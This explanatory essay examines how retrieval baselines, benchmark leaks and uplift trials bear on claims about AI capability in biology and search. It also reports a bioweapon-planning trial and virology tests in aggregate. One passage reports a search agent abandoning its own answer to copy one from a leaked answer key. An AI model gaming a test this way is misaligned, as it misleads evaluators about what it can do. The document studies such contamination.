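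EnzBert, a trained protein language model, does well on the easier task of sorting enzymes into six broad classes. In *Predicting enzymatic function of protein sequences with attention*, it classified 97% of enzymes correctly, although none was more than 40% identical to a training protein. The previous best model, also trained, managed 87%. EnzBert also scored 96% on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight, so it wasn't just guessing the most common class. Only a similarity search on the same proteins would show how much of the 97% could be achieved by copying the label of a similar training protein.

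The same gap makes other high scores hard to interpret. ProteInfer reached an Fmax of 0.977 on EC numbers with a random split, which leaves many closely related proteins in both the training and test sets. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline* (Hua and Grimaud, 2026) reports a score of 0.90 for full EC numbers, far above the best score of 0.639 in *EC-Bench*. The two tests used different proteins, so the difference may come more from the proteins than from the predictors.

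### Runs N' Poses

Drug researchers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein. The ligand's position and orientation are called its pose. Co-folding models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, after training on measured structures from the public Protein Data Bank.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested four of these models: AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 complexes (proteins with their ligands) that the Protein Data Bank released after the models' training cutoff of September 30, 2021. They sorted the complexes by similarity to the training data.

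The similarity score is itself a nearest-neighbor search. As *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) explains, it compares the shape and chemical features of a ligand's measured pose with those of the ligands in the training structures. A training ligand's score is lowered if it sits at a different site on the protein, and the highest resulting score is used. A high score means a training ligand of similar shape occupies much the same place in a related protein.

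Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version for public use that leaves out the ligands with the most lookalikes in the training data, divides 2,073 complexes into these bands:

| Similarity to the training data (0–100) | Complexes |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 |
| 20–30 | 106 |
| 30–40 | 149 |
| 40–50 | 272 |
| 50–60 | 301 |
| 60–70 | 364 |
| 70–80 | 328 |
| 80–100 | 477 |

More than half of the complexes score at least 60, and fewer than 9% score below 30. An overall success rate would mostly reflect familiar cases, even though every complex was released after the cutoff.

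Škrinjar and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly as similarity decreased, and concluded that the models "largely memorise ligand poses from their training data". *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that, for the 90 ligands in the lowest similarity band, AlphaFold 3 got 28.9% of the poses right (26 ligands) and Protenix 21.1% (19 ligands). AlphaFold 3's average error was about 11 ångströms, roughly the length of a typical drug molecule, so many of the failures must have put the ligand in the wrong place. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, the chemist Pat Walters notes that two newer models, PEARL and OF3p, did impressively on several benchmarks but still struggled with the unfamiliar complexes in Runs N' Poses.

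These results are strong evidence that the models depend on similar examples, but weaker evidence of memorization in the strict sense. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* points out that each complex has one similarity score, which describes the correct pose, not the predicted one. If the correct pose resembles a training example, a correct prediction will resemble it too, however the model arrived at it. Wrong predictions are more informative, because a model that puts a new ligand where a ligand from training was bound, instead of at the new ligand's actual site, has probably copied.

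The choice of similarity measure also affects what a study can find. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied a related task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds, and found that co-folding models benefited from familiar protein families but not from familiar ligands. Within unfamiliar families, they even did somewhat better on new ligands than on familiar ones. A benchmark that sorted its cases only by ligand would have missed the models' reliance on familiar protein families. Runs N' Poses also considers the binding site, so it is less likely to miss this kind of effect.

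Scientists often deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank months before its release, so a structure released after the cutoff may have been deposited before it. *BioEmu2* (2026) excluded 584 Runs N' Poses systems because their structures had been deposited by the cutoff date. Without this exclusion, anyone who selects training data by deposit date would train on some of the test answers.

### The CRISPR-like system

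Similarity search finds relatives of what biologists already know. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic, that this makes it poor at finding anything unexpected. The usual programs collect relatives of a known system and sort them by features chosen in advance, so anything unusual outside those features goes unnoticed until an expert looks at the sequence.

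About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database, concentrating on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang Mengran says the agent then compared known enzyme families and searched the literature before passing the case to people.

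Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 23, 2026) said the company's scientists had given "only high-level direction". Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the team had also used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, and Mestre feared that the team's information had been used to train later models. Recul reports that he told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove where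 Claude's result came from. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Some other biologists doubt that the result was new to the field. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes: "Many of us know about these systems."

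A literature search can test Anthropic's statement about published work but not Mestre's claim, because even a perfect search would have missed drafts on a private account and made the system look new. Someone independent would have to compare dated drafts from Copenhagen with Anthropic's records to establish who saw the repeats first.

A search also could not have shown how Claude reached its result. Even an earlier paper from Copenhagen would not have proved copying, because both groups could examine the DNA in databases. Yoon and colleagues have better evidence from the agents' transcripts, in which Claude reads the sequence and remarks on the repeats. They traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably noticed the repeats in the data, although the transcripts, like Aletheia's logs, can't rule out help from something in its training.

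According to Bot Mutiny's account of the technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but in the later analysis the scientists gave directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. The scientists had also narrowed the search considerably before the first agent started by choosing to look at reverse transcriptases.

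## Questions written to resist search engines

Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by their similarity to known structures, so readers can see how a model does on the unfamiliar ones. Test designers can also use a retrieval baseline earlier, when they choose the questions. They run a search method on a pool of candidates and drop the questions it answers correctly. The remaining questions are search-resistant, or "Google-proof" if the search method was a person with a web browser.

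### Science questions that two programs got wrong

An early example is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for children aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (*Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, 2018) ran two programs on every question, both using the same 280 gigabytes of web text.

The retrieval program adds each answer option to the question in turn and searches for the combination. It gives each option the search engine's score for the best-matching sentence that shares a meaningful word with both the question and the option. The program then picks the option with the highest score.

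The co-occurrence program looks only at which words tend to appear near each other. It uses pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The result is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The program pairs each word or short phrase in the question with each one in the option, averages the result over all the pairs, and picks the option with the highest average.

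Both programs can answer "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure. Both fail on a question that asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the answer is luster. They fail because no sentence in the web text closely matches this, and because "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness".

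The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. Because of this selection, the retrieval program scores only 1% on the Challenge Set's test questions and the co-occurrence program 2%, and those points come from partial credit for ties between options. Over the whole test, each program gets about half of the questions right.

Filtering can produce such scores even when the questions it keeps are no harder than the rest. Suppose two people who choose answers at random did the filtering. With four options per question, both would be wrong on about 56% of the questions. They would score zero on those, but on a second try each would get about 25%.

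When Clark and colleagues gave the same retrieval program a different collection, with 14 million science-related sentences, its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1% to 20%, not far below random guessing. Six other systems that had no part in selecting the questions provide better evidence that the questions are hard. They scored between 24% and 27%, and none did significantly better than guessing. However, most of them began with the same kind of simple search and could only work with the sentences it found.

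The Challenge questions resisted search partly because the original program searched poorly. Clark and colleagues estimated that the collection of science sentences mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had people search the collection in their own words, and simple rewording often turned up sentences that were much more useful. On a subset of the questions, a program that reads text and extracts answers scored 42 points higher when it received sentences that people had selected.

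Boratko and colleagues also show that the same question can require either lookup or reasoning, depending on what the search returns. One ARC question asks how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. If the search finds a sentence about trees changing solar energy into chemical energy, matching the words is enough. If it finds only that plants do this and that trees are plants, the solver has to combine the two facts. Other Challenge questions need little reasoning, such as "Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?" Yet *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists the Challenge set as a "reasoning-intensive" benchmark.

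### Questions that people couldn't answer with the web

GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", used people to filter its questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four options. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. The outsiders got 34% right, while the experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they recognized in retrospect.

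Random guessing gives 25%, so the outsiders' 34% overstates how often they found the answer. If they guessed blindly whenever their search failed, they found the answers to about 12% of the questions, because 12% plus a quarter of the remaining 88% is 34%. By the same calculation, the experts knew the answers to about 53%.

Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. As in ARC, selecting questions this way skews the baseline scores. It guarantees the two experts a perfect score and the outsiders a very low one, so neither score shows how well similar people would do on a fresh attempt. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and later models have scored much higher.

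The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It measures whether someone can solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Review, editing and a trial on non-experts reduced these to 322, of which 221 include an image.

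Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average, even though each answered only questions in their own specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and those released in April 2025.

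Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent scores, comparing 13 open models on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the test. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing on each statement would have a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, so luck matters much less than in GPQA.

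| On the 107 text-only questions (July 2026 version) | Score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Human experts | 21.1% |

These scores aren't comparable with o3's 43.8%, which is from the original test with images. The models in the table had no tools and no web access, so they couldn't look anything up during the test.

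### From "people couldn't find it" to "the model worked it out"

If skilled people with a search engine couldn't find an answer, a model that gives it didn't necessarily work it out, because the people may have run out of time. Half an hour is long for a multiple-choice question but short for a literature search, and failing to find an answer in that time is weak evidence of what the same people would find in a week.

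The searchers may also have lacked the knowledge to search well. A chemist looking up a physics question may not know the name of the relevant effect, or may scroll past the right formula without recognizing it. The same difficulty arose in searches for solutions to Erdős's problems, where one answer was an offhand remark in a paper on something else. This objection is weaker for the VCT, because its searchers were virologists working in their own specialties.

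Recall is the hardest explanation to rule out. A model has trained on far more text than anyone can read in half an hour, and it doesn't need to guess which words a useful page uses. A fact in an old thesis that no search engine ranks highly may be nearly impossible to find by searching but easy for a model to recall.

SecureBio describes the VCT as a test of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and rarely write down, which could make the answers harder for a model to recall. If the answers were nowhere in the model's training data, a score above 50% would be good evidence that it inferred them from related facts. But some answers may have been written down, and nobody outside the companies that train these models can check whether the training data includes them. A test score also can't show whether a novice would achieve more with the model's help, which takes a trial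 with actual novices.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on GPQA, with and without access to the web. These agents are AI programs that decide for themselves what to search for and which pages to read. Their scores hardly changed. Web search helped them about as little as it had helped the human outsiders, so the questions apparently still deserved the name "Google-proof" in 2025. The agents' correct answers must then have come mostly from recall or reasoning, but the experiment can't separate the two.

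### When the answers appear online

A question written to resist search engines no longer works once someone posts it online with its answer. Anyone can then find the answer in seconds by searching for the question's wording.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI looked for such cases in the agents' search records. Besides GPQA, they used SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions by experts in many subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. About 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% in GPQA were contaminated. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in the uploaded answer key and gave that one instead.

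Contaminated questions might just be easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 percentage points, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped. Because they make up only 3.4% of the test, the drop lowers the total score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on a test like HLE, where only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 from its o4-mini.

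The true effect could be larger or smaller. The program recognized leaks only by web address, so it missed any on blogs, in papers or on other sites. When the search was limited to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below normal, which suggests that later pages had also helped. This is uncertain because many pages lack the information the date filter relies on. On the other hand, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3% is not a general rate.

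A link to a benchmark also doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer, an objection that Wang and colleagues raise against this method. They checked six medical benchmarks for three grades of search-time contamination: links to the benchmark, pages with the question's wording or source, and pages with the answer. Their main experiment used the agent Tongyi Deep Research. Contamination was worst on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, where the agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the 2,089 questions.

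Only leaked answers reliably improved accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it saw the leaked answer and 79% afterwards, though some of this rise is artificial because a missing provisional answer counted as wrong. Links alone had no consistent effect, and accuracy was often lower when the agent saw pages with only the question's wording.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure is for 149 questions from HLE, and it matches the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%). For 66 of the other 72, the only sign was a suspicious link, which Wang and colleagues found does not reliably help the agent. The agent found a leaked answer to only three questions. Without those three, its score would be 23.3%, so the inflation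 is probably closer to 1.5 points.

The same calculation gives about 2.5 points for MedMCQA and less than half a point for each of the other four benchmarks. These estimates may be somewhat low, because the method for detecting leaked answers found only 83% of them when checked against human judgments.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks could have added two points at most. The larger problem is that such a test is now so easy that it reveals little about search or reasoning.

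Removing names from a test is not enough to hide its source. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores on various benchmarks, using only descriptions that omitted the benchmarks' names and all results. When people checked 60 of the descriptions, 59 passed as anonymous and none revealed a score. But when GPT-5 could use its built-in web search, about 70% of the papers behind the test cases became identifiable, and those papers contained the scores it was supposed to predict.

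Park and colleagues therefore replaced the web search with their own search tool, which covers an archive of research papers but leaves out the source papers for each case. With this tool, GPT-5's average error fell only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points on a scale of 100. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them, and its error was about the same. So GPT-5 could make these predictions without finding the answers, which an experiment with ordinary web search could not have shown.

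### Searching or checking

A search agent can also search the web only to confirm an answer it already suspects. Its logs then show real searches, even though the answer came from elsewhere. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents do this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long, persistent web browsing.

Models can answer many BrowseComp questions without any tools, even though the answers are supposed to be very hard to find. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four attempts, and other models got between about 20% and 26%.

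The researchers then let agents search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. MiniMax's score fell to 8%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, even though the agents could have ignored the useless results and answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that the agents use search to confirm their own guesses and make mistakes when they find no confirmation. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and were misleading, so an agent that trusted its sources over its memory would also have done badly.

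The search records are more convincing. The agents built more than half of their queries around information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in the search results. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. The facts come from sources such as sports results, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities. Every model they tested without tools scored below 2%, so recall was nearly useless. With web search, average scores over four attempts were much lower than on BrowseComp:

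| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that scores drop 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp to its new test, but its full results for 11 models show drops of about 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop. It scored the lowest of the 11 on BrowseComp and ranked second among the seven open models on the new test.

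Models could score lower on LiveBrowseComp because its questions are harder. To check this, the researchers had people try questions from both benchmarks and required them to search for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, and took similar amounts of time. This is a good use of an internet-only control because it makes it likely that the models scored lower because they lost the benefit of prior knowledge. The original BrowseComp scores may still be useful, since someone who wants an answer may not care whether the agent found it or already knew it and checked.

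### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough way to stop agents from finding leaked answers is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this for BrowseComp, using documents that people have checked. Every agent can search the same pages, and nobody can add an answer key later, though a model can still answer from memory. The score depends on the search tool as well as the model. GPT-5 got 55.9% right with BM25, which matches words much as TF-IDF does, and 70.1% with a tool that compares embeddings.

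Restricting agents to reputable sources takes fewer resources, but it can lead them to leaked answers if the test questions come from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to Wang and colleagues' 100 MedQA questions. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on a different benchmark with questions based on PubMed articles.

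Wang and colleagues also ask developers to publish complete search logs, including every query and every page the agent visited. Commercial systems usually show only a summary and some links, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent found evidence or an answer key. Once logs are published, somebody has to read them or check the work of a program that does. Han and colleagues also recommend logs, but point out that publishing them can spread the test questions to new places on the web.

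Benchmark developers can also restrict access to the questions. HLE and GPQA both require people to request access on Hugging Face, but the leaked copies came from users who re-uploaded the datasets without that restriction. Both datasets contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers find the questions in their training data and remove them, but some of the people who made copies had deleted it. Keeping a test completely private would prevent this copying, but outsiders couldn't check the questions for mistakes and would have to trust whoever runs the test.

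Writing new questions avoids most of these problems but takes the most work. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers discarded it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. If all three used the full half hour, this step took about 500 hours for the 335 questions that passed, not counting the rejected questions, the writing or the checks by four other people. The work also has to be repeated, because facts that are new this year will be in later models' training data. The researchers have published their dataset on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found the leaked copies of older tests.

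## Uplift trials that compare AI users with internet users

A novice with a capable model may never ask it the right question, or may be unable to follow its good advice. An uplift trial therefore measures directly how much the model helps people. One group attempts a task with AI and the web, an internet-only control group attempts the same task, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do.

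### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, of whom 77 could use AI and 76 could not.

Random assignment prevents participants from choosing their own group. If they could choose, people who are good with computers might favor the AI group, and any lead that group had could be due to their skill rather than the AI. With enough participants, random assignment also evens out differences that nobody thought to measure. An independent statistician assigned Active Site's participants using a public source of random numbers, so the staff couldn't influence who got AI.

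Keeping AI away from the control group has become harder, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the laboratory's network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post there, so that they couldn't ask other people for help. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional help from AI. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

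Other studies rely more on trusting participants not to use AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had control participants use a search engine's "Web" tab, which hides the AI summaries. They acknowledge that they can't rule out secret use of AI, which would probably improve the control group's results and make the uplift look smaller.

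Participants inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot, and those who are may try harder because they expect to do well. Graders, however, don't need to know which group a sample came from. Active Site gave each participant a code and a pseudonym, and two couriers who had no part in the grading mixed the groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

The usual summary of such a trial is the risk ratio:

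risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet alone

If 30 of 100 AI users and 20 of 100 internet users succeed, the risk ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the groups did equally well, and a ratio below 1 means the AI users did worse. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness, but here the "risk" is the chance of success.

People who drop out complicate this calculation. In Active Site's trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Excluding them would undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who struggle without AI may be the most likely to quit.

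A trial can also miss uplift because its task is too easy or too hard. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people try basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that there was no sign of uplift, but that both groups did surprisingly well. When people without AI succeed at nearly everything, AI has little room to improve their results. A task that almost nobody can complete is just as uninformative, and Active Site's trial came close to this.

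### Trials of written plans

The earliest trials tested only planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial in which the research organization RAND had 12 teams of three people plan a fictional biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots from 2023. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The AI teams averaged 3.30 and the internet teams 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. Three extra teams with different backgrounds, all with AI, produced both the best and the worst of the 15 plans, so a team's members probably mattered more than its access to AI.

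OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested individuals instead of teams. Of the 50 biology experts and 50 students who took part, half had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the accuracy of participants' written answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant, so both could plausibly be due to chance. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one, which may be why the students gained less.

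Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as conclusive. RAND had only four control teams in its main comparison, and OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. Finding no significant difference in trials this small is weak evidence that there is none.

Anthropic's 2025 trial had a clearer result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people. It lists no comparable trial by the six other developers it covers. One of them is OpenAI, whose 2024 study was presumably too old to be included.

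Developers now publish some of these trials in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail:

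| Group | Participants | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than an internet-only control group of six people, but nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical mistakes. The comparison between models is less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the participants differed or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist, so the biologists seem to have added little.

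The same system card describes another trial, in which ten biologists worked with Mythos Preview on plans for a catastrophe. Graders compared the plans with those from earlier models. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can show whether a new model is more dangerous than earlier ones, but not how much more it helps than the internet alone.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, encourages the company to run larger evaluations with human participants.

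### Novices on written and computer tasks

In a February 2026 study, Zhang, Knight and their colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people from non-STEM backgrounds such as English and film answered the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks. The AI users could switch between models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

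Novices without AI answered correctly about 5% of the time, and novices with AI more than 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues summarize this as AI users being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. AI users therefore had about four times the odds of answering correctly, but were about three and a half times as accurate.

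The uplift varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology planning task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

AI users did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the planning task in the last row, the control group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the research paper on which this task was based, and they think this removed most of the advantage of AI. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding information that the internet users couldn't find in time. However, the instructions for the planning task accidentally left out something that participants needed to know, which weakens this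 evidence.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favors the novices.

Models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices could have submitted a model's answer unchanged, so they must have asked poor questions, chosen the wrong model or rejected correct answers. More than 80% of AI users tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when those answers conflicted. Participants who relied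 on the models more tended to score higher. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add something on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found full questions from this test and from LAB-Bench online. The researchers ended data collection for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the answers to LAB-Bench. Leaked answers could account for some or all of the novices' lead over the models, much as they inflated the scores of Perplexity's search agents.

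The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the order was fixed in advance and not random. A participant may have learned biology from a model and used it later in a question without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller. A bigger concern is that most of the eight task sets depend on the same ten people. They were mostly paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, and they could stop when they felt they were making no progress. A determined attacker with only the internet might keep searching for much longer.

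### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. They had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates, about half of them in biology-related fields. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no instructions beyond safety training, so they had to work out what to use and how.

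They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these formed the core sequence, which represents the main skills needed to make a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group had the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Active Site's summary and the paper give these success rates:

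| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row, which the researchers registered as their main outcome before the trial began, shows no uplift. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at this task, significantly more than the 63% of internet users who did. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out.

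In the internet group, 55% of the novices learned to grow cells using web pages and videos. The researchers had expected this task to be hard without a teacher, because it requires practiced manual skill and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy.

### Why the interval is so wide

Four of the 77 AI users and five of the 76 internet users completed the core sequence:

risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.052 ÷ 0.066 = 0.79

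Taken at face value, AI users were 21% less likely to succeed. But if two more of them had done so, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have seemed to help. The confidence interval shows how much such accidents could matter. A common way to calculate it starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

Dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6, gives the lower end of the range, 0.22, and multiplying by the same number gives the upper end, 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

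Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on how many people succeeded. The number of participants has little effect by itself. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would be about 0.5 to 1.2, which would rule out a doubling.

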